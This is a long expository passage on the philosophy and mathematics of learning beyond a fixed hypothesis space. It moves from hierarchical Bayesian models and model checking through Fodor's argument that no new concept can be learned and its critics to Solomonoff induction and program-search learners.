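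Now add a level. Let $\varphi$ stand for a setting that decides how likely each hypothesis is. The prior of $h$ is an average over the possible settings:

$$p(h) = \int p(h \mid \varphi)\,p(\varphi)\,d\varphi$$

If $p(h \mid \varphi) = 0$ for every setting that the upper level allows, the integral is zero. A third level, with its own setting $\psi$, only replaces $p(\varphi)$ with another average, $\int p(\varphi \mid \psi)\,p(\psi)\,d\psi$. Averaging over any number of levels gives a single prior on $h$, and if that prior is zero, it stays zero.

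Adding levels can still sometimes widen the support. Suppose an upper level chooses between AND, with probability 0.9, and OR, with probability 0.1, and the program then picks evenly among the ten rules it can build with the chosen word. Six rules, such as "red" and "everything", appear on both lists, so the program can now express 14 of the 16 rules. "Red or round" has a prior of $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. The three objects in the table eliminate every other rule the program can express, so it correctly concludes that red, round objects are accepted, though it has never seen one. A program that gave all sixteen rules equal weight could not reach that conclusion from the same objects.

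The nested program has wider support than a program with only AND, but only because somebody put OR on the upper level's list. "Red or round, but not both" still has a prior of zero, so if it were the true rule, the program would fail just as the dax program did.

### What the extra levels buy

In *Learning overhypotheses*, the extra levels make later learning faster. The philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. A single black marble from a new bag is now good evidence that all the marbles in that bag are black. Goodman called the belief that each bag is uniform in colour an *overhypothesis*. Kemp and colleagues use the word for any abstract knowledge that sets up a hypothesis space at the level below.

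Their model has three levels. The lowest is the share of black marbles in each bag. The middle level consists of two numbers: $\beta$, the average share of black across all the bags, and $\alpha$, which is small if each bag is nearly uniform and large if every bag is close to the average. The top level is a prior on $\alpha$, which they fixed in advance. If a new bag yields one black marble, then for given values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the probability that the next is black too is

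$$\frac{\alpha\beta + 1}{\alpha + 1}$$

Before any data, the expected values are $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which give 0.75. Kemp and colleagues then supplied data from ten all-white bags and ten all-black ones. A version of the model that could not revise $\alpha$ and $\beta$ still gave 0.75 for a new bag. The full model inferred that $\alpha$ was small and gave 0.99. (A value of about 0.02 would be small enough.)

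A model can even learn abstract knowledge before concrete knowledge. In another simulation, the model received two marbles from each of 32 bags. Twenty-two pairs were mixed, five were white and five were black. The model ended up more certain about $\alpha$ and $\beta$ than about the individual bags, because it had only two marbles from each bag but could use all 32 pairs to learn about bags in general.

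Kemp and colleagues applied the same model to an experiment in which Linda Smith and her co-workers taught 17-month-olds the names of four new categories. The two training objects in each category had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. When the children later heard a name for an unfamiliar object and had three others to choose from, they extended the name to the one with the same shape 70 per cent of the time. The model also preferred the shape match. For it to handle shapes that were not in the training data, Kemp and colleagues had to give it ten possible shapes and assume that it could recognise a new shape as a shape. An overhypothesis like "things with the same name have the same shape" can cover shapes the program has never met, but only if the code already allows for them.

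Other models leave the number of categories open. The best-known ones use a *Dirichlet process*. After $n$ items, the next one joins an existing category of size $k$ with probability $k/(n+\gamma)$, or starts a new category with probability $\gamma/(n+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a positive number that the programmer chooses. With $\gamma = 1$, the expected number of categories is about five after 100 items and about ten after 10,000, and it keeps growing without limit as items are added.

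Kemp and colleagues tested a model that had to infer the number of kinds from the data. They gave it two categories of solid objects and two of substances, with two examples of each category. Members of an object category shared a shape, while members of a substance category shared a material. The model separated objects from substances and learned to generalise by shape for objects and by material for substances.

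In one sense, this is a program outgrowing its list of hypotheses. Kemp and colleagues point out that "hypothesis space" can mean the set of hypotheses a system is currently considering, which can grow when a new category appears, or the set of all states the system could reach on any possible input, which can't. Their prior gave some probability to every way of grouping the categories before the first example arrived. In a Dirichlet process, each new category also draws its properties from a distribution fixed beforehand, so the thousandth category will have the same kinds of property as the first.

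They think one should keep adding levels until the knowledge at the top is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate, so they do not claim that everything is learnable. Kemp's *The acquisition of inductive constraints* (2007) likewise says that some constraints are innate and others almost certainly learned. Extra levels reduce what a programmer has to specify, sometimes by a lot, but the top level still has to come from outside the model.

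### Checking and replacing the model

When a statistical model fails, statisticians usually write another one. Gelman and Shalizi count checking and revising models among the crucial parts of Bayesian data analysis, but argue that neither is Bayesian inference, which works out what follows from the data if the model is right.

One of their examples comes from Gelman's work on income and voting in the United States. He and his colleagues began with a model in which the probability that someone votes Republican depends on their state $s$ and their income $x$:

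$$\Pr(\text{Republican}) = \text{logit}^{-1}(a_s + b\,x)$$

The function $\text{logit}^{-1}$ turns any number into a probability. Each state has its own starting level $a_s$, but the effect of income, $b$, is the same in every state. The researchers plotted the fitted curves against the survey averages and found that they did not match. They then gave each state its own slope $b_s$ and found that the voting gap between rich and poor is much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The original model assigned zero prior probability to slopes that differed between states, so fitting it to a survey of any size could not have led to this finding.

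To run these checks, an analyst uses the fitted model to generate imaginary data sets and compares some feature of them with the same feature of the real data. Consider the program that settled on "red" after 100 objects. Its model passes a check on the total number of wrong labels, because the code assumes that about one label in ten is wrong and "red" disagrees with exactly 10 of the 100. But the model fails a check on objects that are round and not red. The program saw only ten of these, and "red" disagrees with the label on every one. If "red" were the true rule, the chance of all ten labels being wrong would be one in ten billion. The analyst can therefore reject the model without having an alternative. The failed check also shows where the model goes wrong, which strongly suggests adding "or round" to the rule.

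John Kruschke, a psychologist, agreed that checks are essential but argued that they can be Bayesian. *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* (Kruschke, 2013) shows that a check's result can depend heavily on which feature one measures. Kruschke generated 50 data points from a curve and fitted a straight line. The bend was visible, but a reasonable measure of it gave a p-value of 0.116, too high to reject the line. He then fitted the correct model and noticed a slight twist among its outliers. A measure he devised for the twist gave a p-value of 0.032, low enough by the usual standard to reject the model that had produced the data.

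Kruschke advises skipping the p-value, writing a larger model that includes the suspected pattern, and estimating how strong the pattern is. When he added a term for curvature to the straight line, the estimate was clearly above zero. This is good advice about p-values, but somebody has to think of the extra term first, and his account of that step is more speculative. He suggests that seeing a pattern in a graph may itself be Bayesian inference, carried out by a mind with a large stock of possible patterns. He accepts that the alternatives an analyst considers still depend on a "mental prior". If so, the zero-prior result would apply to the analyst too.

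Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, granted that Kruschke was perhaps right that the comparison could be Bayesian. They described the gap in their account by imagining an artificial intelligence that does statistics. It would have no problem with inference, and they could "just about imagine" it expanding its models with some alphabet of parts. But they did not see how it could check a model without a "homunculus", a little person inside, to look at the graphs. Gelman (2013), in *why waste time philosophizing*, proposed a research project in which a program might build models recursively from a specified list of distributions and transformations, and check them automatically.

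Programs now do both jobs, with a language model in place of the homunculus. The cycle of building, fitting, criticising and revising a model is called *Box's loop*, after the statistician George Box. In the *BoxingGym* (2025) version, the language model GPT-4o receives the data as text, the previous model and notes on earlier attempts, and writes a new model as a short program. *auto-psych* (2026) describes a system that also runs psychology experiments on people recruited online. One agent looks for statistics on which the current model fails, and another reads the failures and writes new models. The best-fitting new model joins the theories that the next experiment must distinguish.

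Such loops are no longer unusual. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes AutoCog, which designs experiments to separate competing theories of human behaviour and then revises the weaker theory. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses an adapted Box's loop as a baseline. Kruschke's warning still applies to automated critics. *auto-psych* passes along any failure significant at the 0.05 level, and his spurious twist would have met that threshold.

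These systems show that a program can check and replace its own models, but not that it will find the right replacement. That is enough to make premise 4 false as a general claim about learning, though the premise is true of any one model while Bayes' rule is updating it. A program that replaces the model does more than reweight hypotheses, because it can give positive probability to one that had none.

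By the definition used here, every model the program might write was already in its hypothesis space, so a defender of the argument can still appeal to premise 3. But that space now contains whatever a language model can write in a general-purpose programming language, which is a far weaker limit than ten conjunctions.

### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Philosophers have tried to allow for new hypotheses within probability theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, use the example of a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive. If the two hypotheses were equally probable at first, the kitchen is now more than three million times as likely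 to be careless as careful. But even a careless kitchen would produce this result only about once in 3,000 visits. It occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive.

This is a sensible thought, but contaminated strips were not among her hypotheses. The standard account therefore gives that possibility a prior of zero, which no later evidence can raise.

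The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists should include a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. When somebody thinks of a new theory, it can take its probability from the catch-all's share. But the catch-all makes no predictions. Suppose the inspector had given it a prior of 0.1 and split the rest evenly among her other hypotheses. To update, she needs the probability of five positive tests if the catch-all is true, and she has no basis for choosing one. If she picks one in a million, the catch-all ends up at 0.07 per cent, and if she picks one half, it ends up at 99.7 per cent. Gelman and Shalizi object similarly that even if one could calculate this number, it would have a large effect on the other probabilities.

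Shimony thought the catch-all should have no numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn build on this in their *open-minded Bayesianism*, which leaves both the catch-all's prior and its predictions unspecified. The inspector then can't say how probable it is that the kitchen is careless, but she can still compare the hypotheses she has, because the unknown quantities cancel in the ratios. When she thinks that the strips might be contaminated, she takes that hypothesis out of the catch-all and gives it a prior retroactively. The ratio between her old hypotheses stays the same. If all three hypotheses have equal priors, the evidence she already had makes contamination 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

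As a result, all her conclusions are conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses she has considered. Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge this drawback and accept it.

Their method also has a technical drawback. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that it loses the classical guarantee that a learner will approach the truth if the true hypothesis is available to it. The problem arises when people keep proposing new hypotheses tailored to the data already seen. Suppose a coin is fair, and after every toss somebody proposes that it was bound to produce exactly the sequence seen so far. After 20 tosses, that hypothesis fits the data about a million times better than "fair" does. The next toss may refute it, but then somebody proposes a new one. The paper offers a version of the method that avoids this problem by giving a new hypothesis no advantage from old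 evidence. This restores a form of the guarantee, but the inspector would have to order more dishes before she could blame the strips.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a related rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, for people who become aware of new possibilities. Like open-minded Bayesianism, it keeps the ratios among the probabilities of the old possibilities fixed. The main objection is that a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose a player in the red-or-round game thinks "red" and "round" are equally likely, and then first realises that the person who chose the rule might be colour-blind. A colour-blind person would be less likely to choose a rule about red, so the player should now favour "round", although no new object has appeared. The same objection applies to open-minded Bayesianism.

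All these rules apply only once somebody has come up with the new hypothesis. The inspector's result might prompt her to look for one, but no calculation with her two original hypotheses would produce the idea of contaminated strips. Wenmackers and Romeijn treat the decision to introduce a new theory as completely external to their model.

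## Fodor's argument that no new concept can be learned

The person using a statistical model can invent its hypotheses, but a theory of how that person learns has to explain where her hypotheses come from. Jerry Fodor argued for more than thirty years that they can't come from learning. If he was right, premise 3 applies to people as much as to programs.

For Fodor, a concept is a mental representation that expresses a property, as DOG expresses the property of being a dog. He held that people think in a *language of thought*, an inner code with primitives and rules for combining them, like the dax program's code but much richer. Rule and Piantadosi distinguish three versions of his argument, and a reply that works against one can fail against another.

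### 1975: expressive power cannot grow

Fodor began by separating learning a concept from acquiring it in some other way. A blow to the head or a brain operation might leave someone with a new concept, but that wouldn't be learning, because neither is evidence about what the concept applies to. Learning needs a rational connection between an experience and its result. The only process Fodor could think of with such a connection was forming and testing hypotheses.

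Faculty of Language's *Fodor on Concepts* (2013), a blog post in his defence, uses a task much like the dax game, in which a learner sorts cards into "mivs" and non-mivs. If the answer is "red and round", the cards can confirm it, but only if she is already able to form that hypothesis. In general:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and confirming one of them.
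2. The correct hypothesis has to express the content of the concept.
3. If the learner can express that content with concepts she already has, the new concept adds nothing to what she can express.
4. If she can't, she can't form the hypothesis, so she can't learn the concept.
5. Learning therefore never increases what a mind can express.

Fodor called what happens in such experiments "belief fixation". The learner comes to believe that mivs are the red and round cards, but she gains only a belief about concepts she already had. The zero-prior result is the probabilistic version of this point. Rule and Piantadosi compare the conclusion to the fact that no program written in Python will enable the language to express something it couldn't express already.

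Fodor accepted that a better memory might let a mind have thoughts it could not manage before, but he doubted that learning would cause such changes, and he found practical limits theoretically uninteresting. His claim is about what a mind cannot express at all, not what it cannot manage in practice. He also left it unclear whether someone who combines RED and ROUND for the first time has learned a concept.

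### 1981: most concepts have no parts

In 1981 Fodor allowed that a learner might gain a concept such as RED AND ROUND by rational means. Her mind could first hold the combination only as a hypothesis, unavailable to memory and reasoning. Once evidence confirmed the hypothesis, the rest of her mind could use the combination.

But Fodor thought this hardly ever happens, because few everyday concepts are combinations. "Bachelor" may mean "unmarried man", but attempts to define most other words have failed. For example, painting can't just be covering a surface with paint, since someone who knocks over a tin covers the floor with paint without painting it. He also considered *prototypes*, mental summaries of what typical examples are like, and objected that they don't combine as concepts do. Combining the typical brown thing with the typical cow does not give the typical brown cow.

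If a concept has no parts, nobody can assemble it from other concepts. Fodor concluded that nearly all concepts that correspond to single words are innate, including CARBURETOR, and that experience only triggers them. Rule and Piantadosi work out that these innate concepts would include those for nearly all of the 1.4 million entries in the English Wiktionary, as well as for words for things that nobody has invented yet. Fodor seemed uneasy about his conclusion, writing that he didn't expect readers to be convinced and wasn't convinced himself.

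### 2008: not even "green or triangular"

By 2008 Fodor had decided that his argument didn't need the claim about definitions. Suppose somebody is learning the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. She has to test the hypothesis that it applies to things that are green or triangular, which means thinking of things as green or triangular. According to Fodor, anyone who can do that already has the concept, so she had it before she finished testing. He applied the same reasoning to every other concept, with or without parts.

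Fodor no longer concluded that all these concepts are innate. He suggested that people learn a *stereotype*, a statistical summary of the examples they have met, and that the brain then turns it into a concept by a purely biological process. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, point out that this conflicts with his own argument. If learning a stereotype requires testing hypotheses about it, the learner must already have the stereotype. If it doesn't, some learning is not hypothesis testing, and people might learn concepts that way too.

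| Version | What nobody can learn | Fodor's reason | What people can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Primitive concepts | No hypothesis available to the learner could express one | Perhaps combinations |
| 1981 | Nearly all everyday concepts | They are primitive | A few combinations, such as PRIME NUMBER |
| 2008 | Any concept | Testing the hypothesis already uses the concept | Stereotypes |

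All three versions assume that nobody can confirm a hypothesis she is unable to form. The 2008 version also needs a claim about what it takes to have a concept, which is its weakest point. A mind might have everything it needs to build GREEN OR TRIANGULAR without ever having built it.

### Learning without testing hypotheses

Margolis and Laurence reply first to the charge of circularity, using the example of a dancer who missed a class and is working out a Scottish country dance by watching the others. She corrects her description of the sequence after each viewing until only one move is missing. When she sees that move on the last viewing, she is sure what the whole sequence must be, but she has not yet put it together in her mind. When she does, she gains a new complex concept, for which she already had all the evidence.

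If she is less sure of herself, she will form the concept first and check it afterwards. Margolis and Laurence offer several ways to describe this case. In one, she learned the concept when she formed it, because she built it in response to what she saw, and she later learned that it fits the dance. In another, learning takes time and includes both steps. Both descriptions avoid the circle because they don't require her to have had the concept before the learning began.

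They also deny that learning has to involve hypotheses. Someone who has the concepts BLACK and SWAN and sees a black swan for the first time will form BLACK SWAN immediately, without first proposing that this might be the right concept and then looking for evidence. This is still unlike acquiring a concept from a lucky blow to the head, because perception has the function of extracting this sort of information from the surroundings.

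Both examples combine concepts the learner already had, so they don't challenge the 1975 version. To explain how primitive concepts could be learned, Margolis and Laurence use Fodor's own theory of content. On that theory, roughly, a symbol in the mind means "zebra" if zebras reliably activate it and anything else that activates it does so only because zebras do. A child who meets zebras records their shape and stripes and links these to a new symbol. She also assumes that animals of one kind share some hidden nature, so she will stop applying the symbol to a horse that she mistook for a zebra. The symbol now responds to zebras in the way the theory requires, although the child never defined it in terms of stripes or anything else.

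Fodor answered that in such a case the child learns a theory about zebras and merely acquires the concept. The theory might even be false, since the ancient Greeks could think about stars while believing they were holes in the heavens. A person could also get a theory from a blow to the head. Margolis and Laurence reply that a few flukes can't establish Fodor's claim that concept learning is impossible, because he needed to show that no case counts as learning. They also found it ironic that he demanded a definition of learning after arguing for decades that hardly anything has a definition.

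They conclude that learning can increase expressive power. Imagine a program with a camera, a supply of blank symbols and rules for attaching symbols to kinds of animal. Its code never mentions zebras, but it would form the concept ZEBRA if it ran among zebras, and OKAPI if it ran among okapis. If its symbols get their meaning from what activates them, the code alone does not determine what they stand for. Premise 3 is therefore too simple for such a program. But the code and the camera limit which differences the program can detect, so it would use the same symbol for two species that looked and behaved alike to it.

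### Building representations from things that represent nothing

The child in the zebra example starts with representations such as those of stripes and shapes. Shea argues in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that a new representation can grow out of states that represent nothing. He thinks Fodor assumed that any psychological explanation of a new representation must show how it follows rationally from the content of older ones.

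One of Shea's examples is NETtalk, a neural network from 1987 that learned to pronounce written English. It has a layer of units between its input and output, and the activity of these units depends on adjustable connections. Before training, this layer's activity correlates with many features of the text. Shea doesn't count these correlations as representations, because the network is not yet using them to keep track of anything. During training, the researchers corrected the network's choice of sounds. Afterwards, the layer's activity patterns fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants, and the network used this distinction to choose sounds.

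The training procedure adjusted the network's connections using correlations in the text, and this produced a representation of vowels. No step in the process was an inference to a conclusion about vowels, but Shea still counts it as learning because the network extracted information from its surroundings.

Fodor accepted in 2008 that processes like this involve no hypothesis testing. He even wrote that people "jump" from stereotypes to concepts, but he attributed the jump to innate constraints. A defender could correctly reply that training only selects among patterns the network could already have produced, but a possible pattern is not yet a representation. Shea makes a good case that NETtalk did not represent vowels before training, though he doesn't show that it came to represent something its design had ruled out.

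### Thinking of something by luck

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, grants Fodor that all concept learning is hypothesis testing, and that anyone who is able to think of something as green or triangular has the concept. But he denies that everyone who does think of something that way was able to. Suppose Cindy draws a ball at random from a bag of 10,000 numbered balls and gets number 58. She had no ability to draw number 58, and if she tried again she would almost certainly fail.

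Deigan applies this to Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum's model of how children learn about magnetism. The model holds one theory at a time and changes a random part of it, sometimes by adding a new category. It keeps the change if the new theory explains the observations better, and occasionally keeps one that explains them worse, so that it doesn't stay on a theory that no single change would improve. (Methods that explore possibilities by random sampling are called Monte Carlo methods.) Suppose a child divides objects into magnets, which attract one another, and everything else. A random change adds a third category for things like paper clips, which magnets attract but which don't attract one another. The new theory explains the observations better, so the child keeps it.

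The third category first occurs to the child by chance. In Deigan's view, she is then thinking about magnetic objects but does not yet have the concept, because she could not reliably have the thought again. She gets the concept once the theory has proved successful and her search has settled on it. Deigan therefore places learning later than Margolis and Laurence do, who suggest that the dancer learns her concept as soon as she forms it.

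The obvious objection is that whatever a program learns was already in its hypothesis space. Ullman and his co-authors conceded something similar about their own model, writing that in one sense learning only shifts belief from one part of the hypothesis space to another. Deigan thinks they conceded too much. The model constructs each theory as needed, just as an English speaker constructs a new sentence, and being able to construct some theory or other doesn't mean being able to construct any particular one at will.

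This is a good answer to the 2008 version, but it makes concept learning depend on chance to an odd degree. Rule and Piantadosi note that it doesn't cover learners that choose their hypotheses without randomness. Computer models usually run on pseudorandom numbers, so a model restarted with the same settings and data will reach the same theory every time. It would be strange if that alone meant the model had the concept from the beginning. Deigan also doesn't answer the 1975 version, since the rules for constructing theories determine which theories the child could ever arrive at.

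### Carey on counting

The psychologist Susan Carey has given the best-known account of how children might learn something their earlier concepts could not express. Children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what most of the words mean, so the words are at first only placeholders in a list. They can also represent small sets of objects. They match the first few words to sets of the right size, then infer from these few cases that moving to the next word on the list corresponds to adding one more object. Once they apply this to the whole list, they have number concepts that go well beyond the small sets they started with. Carey calls the process *Quinian bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and regards the resulting concepts as new primitives.

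Faculty of Language rejects this on Fodor's grounds that if the right answer is not among a learner's options, no inductive process will put it there. The philosopher Georges Rey made a more careful reply in 2014, arguing that the children could already express number concepts in principle and only had to make them "manifest", meaning available for use. In his terms, bootstrapping increases a mind's "functioning psychological expressive power", which is what the mind can actually work with, but not its "semantic expressive power", which is what its primitives and rules could ever express.

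Whether Rey is right depends on which analogies a child could draw between lists and sets, and Carey doesn't say. Piantadosi and others have built computer models in which this kind of learning happens within a formal language. The language's primitives already define every possible outcome, so Rey's description fits these models well.

Carey answered that Rey's sense of having a concept is "unproblematic, but empty", because even the fiercest opponent of innate ideas agrees that children are born with the potential to develop the concepts they later develop. A commenter on the Faculty of Language post similarly objects that if "innate" covers everything a mind could represent, calling CARBURETOR innate only means that a human brain can represent it and a cat's brain can't. Carey is right that most people who ask whether children learn numbers are not asking about semantic expressive power.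 But premise 3 is about that power, and her account gives no clear example of an increase in it.

### Rule and Piantadosi's answer

Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds probably have no expressive power left to gain, because people seem to be *Turing-universal*, able in principle to carry out every possible computation. They note that Turing modelled his abstract machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and that people can learn and reason about systems known to be universal, some of which have fewer than two dozen rules. If the mind is a computation, then concepts are computations too, and a universal mind with unlimited time and memory could express all of them. It would then make no sense to ask how learning could add to the mind's expressive power.

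The evidence for universality is suggestive but not decisive. Someone who follows a universal machine's rules on paper is using the paper as memory, and following the rules doesn't show that her own thoughts have the same range as the machine. Rule and Piantadosi say they mean more than rule-following. They claim that people can devise, run and analyse effectively any computation, which is harder to demonstrate.

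Real minds also have limits, and because of these limits, learning can change even what a mind can express. Suppose a mind can combine only five symbols at once. It cannot express a concept that takes six primitives. But if it makes two groups of three primitives and names each group, it can express the concept with two symbols. Five groups of five would let it combine 25 primitives, and five groups of those groups would let it combine 125. Psychologists call this *chunking*. Fodor set such limits aside, but Rule and Piantadosi think this was a mistake in a theory about actual people.

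Their second argument targets the 1981 version. Even if DACHSHUND isn't made of simpler concepts, it may be made of simpler computations. A computer stores the letter A as a string of bits, none of which is a letter. Some universal systems can express any computation with only a few such elements. Rule 110, for example, does this with patterns of black and white squares, arranged in rows, and eight rules for changing them. If concepts are computations, each must have a description of this kind.

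This shows that a concept can have parts that are not concepts. It doesn't show that human minds build concepts from such parts when they learn, since a description of DACHSHUND in black and white squares is little evidence of how anyone acquired the concept. Rule and Piantadosi claim only that concepts very likely have this kind of structure. Even that challenges Fodor's argument, because he had inferred that concepts have no parts from the claim that they can't be defined in terms of other concepts. They agree that their objection doesn't affect his 2008 version, which doesn't assume that concepts have no parts.

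To answer that version, they propose that people have concepts to a greater or lesser degree. Let $T(c)$ be the total amount of information it takes to specify concept $c$, and $R(c)$ the amount a particular learner must still get from outside in order to represent it. Both are in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Then

$$\text{degree of possession of } c = T(c) - R(c)$$

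Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate to contain about 587,000 bits. Some of these programs have unlabelled buttons that insert parts of the book, and the user must press them in the right order:

| Word processor | Bits the user must supply | Share the program already has |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | almost none |
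| A button for each of 4,850 sentences | about 52,400 | 91 per cent |
| A button for each of 19 chapters | about 57 | 99.99 per cent |
| One button for the whole book | almost none | almost all |

(Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits for the sentences, but they used the natural logarithm there, and bits require base 2.) All four programs have the same expressive power, because a user can type any text on any of them. But it would be odd to say that the plain keyboard already contains *The Hobbit*, and it is the same mistake to treat the potential to express something as already having it.

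Picking out a hypothesis of probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. In the dax program, learning reduces this number for SMALL OR RED from 2.3 to 1.3 after the small blue dax, and to zero after the large red one. Rule and Piantadosi conclude that belief fixation, which Fodor dismissed, is a way of coming to possess a concept. But the program can't express "small or red, but not both", so the number of bits for that concept is infinite before and after every observation. By their measure, then, a learner still can't acquire a concept that its language can't express, as Fodor argued.

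The link between believing in something and having a concept of it is also open to question. A historian of chemistry may understand phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, and be certain that it doesn't exist. If giving phlogiston a low probability meant having only a weak grasp of the concept, she would barely have it. Rule and Piantadosi could reply that what matters is how easily she can bring the concept to mind, not how strongly she believes in it. That is more plausible, but it implies that a change in belief isn't necessarily a step in acquiring a concept.

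Rule and Piantadosi's *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* seriously undermines the claim that all concepts are innate. It weakens the main premise of the 1981 version of Fodor's argument. It also gives a good reason to reject the 2008 version's assumption that a person either has a concept or doesn't, since someone who once thinks of "green or triangular" and forgets it has a weaker grasp of the concept than someone who uses it every day. But Rule and Piantadosi accept the central claim of the 1975 version. They write that the theoretical expressive capacity of any cognitive system "is predetermined", and they credit Turing with the same observation.

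So Rule and Piantadosi limit the consequences of Fodor's premise instead of refuting it. A mind still can't learn anything its primitives and rules couldn't express, but if those primitives are universal, they can express anything a computer could compute. Rule and Piantadosi assume from the start that every concept is a computation. If some concepts aren't, the limit could still rule them out.

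## Languages that can express every program, and what they leave out

The hypothesis spaces that excluded the truth in earlier examples all had small languages. The dax program had no word for "not", and Gelman's first voting model used the same slope for every state. A universal language has no such gaps because it can express every computable rule.

### One program that can run all the others

In 1936 Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a finite table of commands. A command might be "if you read a 1 in state 3, write a 0, move left and go to state 5". Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* explains how to get from such machines to a universal one. Each table is a finite piece of text, so one can number all the machines mechanically. Turing showed how to build a single machine that takes a number $k$ and some input, and does to the input whatever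 machine $k$ would do. The universal machine's table stays the same whichever machine it imitates.

Suppose a learner's hypotheses are these numbers. Its code contains a procedure for running machine $k$ but does not mention any particular rule. The code still "implies" every hypothesis, but only in the sense that the rules for counting imply every whole number, including those nobody has written down. Premise 3 is true of this learner, but the argument now excludes only uncomputable representations, which no program could have.

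A universal language does not give a learning program new inputs. A dax program with no record of the objects' weights could at most hypothesize that some unrecorded property of each object determines its label.

The code for such a language can be very short. Yang (2017), in *One Model for the Learning of Language*, uses seven basic operations, which join lists, take them apart, check whether one is empty, choose between two options, toss a weighted coin and call other functions. Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, argue that a learner can have infinitely many built-in hypotheses without having much built-in knowledge. They compare this to Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library of every possible book. The phrase "all possible books" describes the whole library, but a typical book in it has no description much shorter than itself. Similarly, a learner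 that starts with every program has almost no information about which one is right, and has to get it from the data and from whatever makes the learner prefer some programs to others.

### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a prior that prefers short programs. His learner sees a string of bits and predicts the next one. If $b$ is the string so far, its prior probability is

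$$\lambda_U(b) = \sum_{\rho \in D_{U,b}} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal language and $\ell(\rho)$ is the length of program $\rho$ in bits. The set $D_{U,b}$ contains every program whose output begins with $b$, except those that only add bits to a shorter program in the set. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, suggests thinking of the sum as roughly the chance that $U$ produces $b$ when given random bits as a program. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the prior of $b$ followed by 1, divided by the prior of $b$.

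Suppose the data so far is ten zeros. One program prints zeros forever, and another prints ten zeros and then ones. If the first is 20 bits long, the second is 35, and we ignore all other programs, the odds on another zero are $2^{15}$ (32,768) to 1.

Every computable sequence has some program, so none has a prior of zero. Suppose a 20-bit program prints the whole sequence. It contributes at least $2^{-20}$ to the prior of every opening stretch. That prior is no larger than the product of the probabilities the learner assigned to the bits that came up. Each time the learner assigned the actual bit a probability of one half or less, this product at least halved. The product can't fall below $2^{-20}$, so the learner did this at most 20 times in the infinite sequence.

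A similar guarantee covers sources that involve chance. If a computable process generates the data, the learner's predictions converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff induction*). For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the predicted probability of heads converges to 0.7. Unlike the dax program, this learner can't run out of hypotheses as long as the source is computable.

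Nobody can compute the sum, because that would require knowing which programs ever print the data. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Turing proved that no program can identify all of these. One can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding $2^{-\ell(\rho)}$ whenever one prints the data. The total rises towards the right value, but, as Rathmanner and Hutter note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), nobody knows how close it is at any stage. Predictions are even harder to approximate. Each is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate may go up or down, and a later estimate may be less accurate than an earlier one.

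The choice of $U$ matters too. A contrived language might have a short command for "ten zeros, then ones" but need a long program for "zeros forever", which would reverse the odds in the example. Programs written in one universal language can run in any other through an interpreter of fixed length, so the limit of 20 poor predictions becomes at most 20 plus the length of the interpreter. This still limits the number of poor predictions over an infinite sequence, but it doesn't help much with predicting the eleventh bit.

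Defenders of the method reply that different versions converge as data accumulates, and that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that defenders can't rely on both replies, because different approximations need not converge. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation, given a suitable language and time limit. So one can infer very little about how well a program will learn from the label "approximation to Solomonoff".

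### A learner that searches over programs

Yang and Piantadosi built a working learner of this general kind and tested it on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One such language contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, with as many b's as a's. The learner sees only strings from the language and has to find a program that generates them.

It has somewhat more primitives than Yang's seven, and its prior favours short combinations of them. Like the model of children learning about magnetism, it searches by making random changes, looking for a short program that fits the strings well. A program that generates aaa gets partial credit when the data contains aaab, so the learner can improve its guesses gradually. It can also build a hypothesis from several smaller functions that call one another.

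For the language just described, the learner found a function that writes an a, tosses a coin to decide whether to insert another copy of the whole pattern, and then writes a b. None of the primitives is defined in terms of nesting or equal numbers. The language abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc is harder because three counts have to match. The learner found a function that puts an a at the front and a c at the end each time it calls itself, while passing along a growing string of b's to insert in the middle. Yang and Piantadosi call this solution clever and nonobvious. They chose the language but did not code this way of representing it.

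They tested 56 formal languages, and in most cases fewer than ten strings were enough. For the language with three matching counts, the learner scored nearly perfectly after about ten strings, while a learner that only memorised strings needed around 100,000. It closely approximated a small English-like grammar after a few hundred strings. An infinite language was sometimes easier to learn than a finite one. "Any number of a's" took less data than "one, two or three a's", because the program that generates it is shorter.

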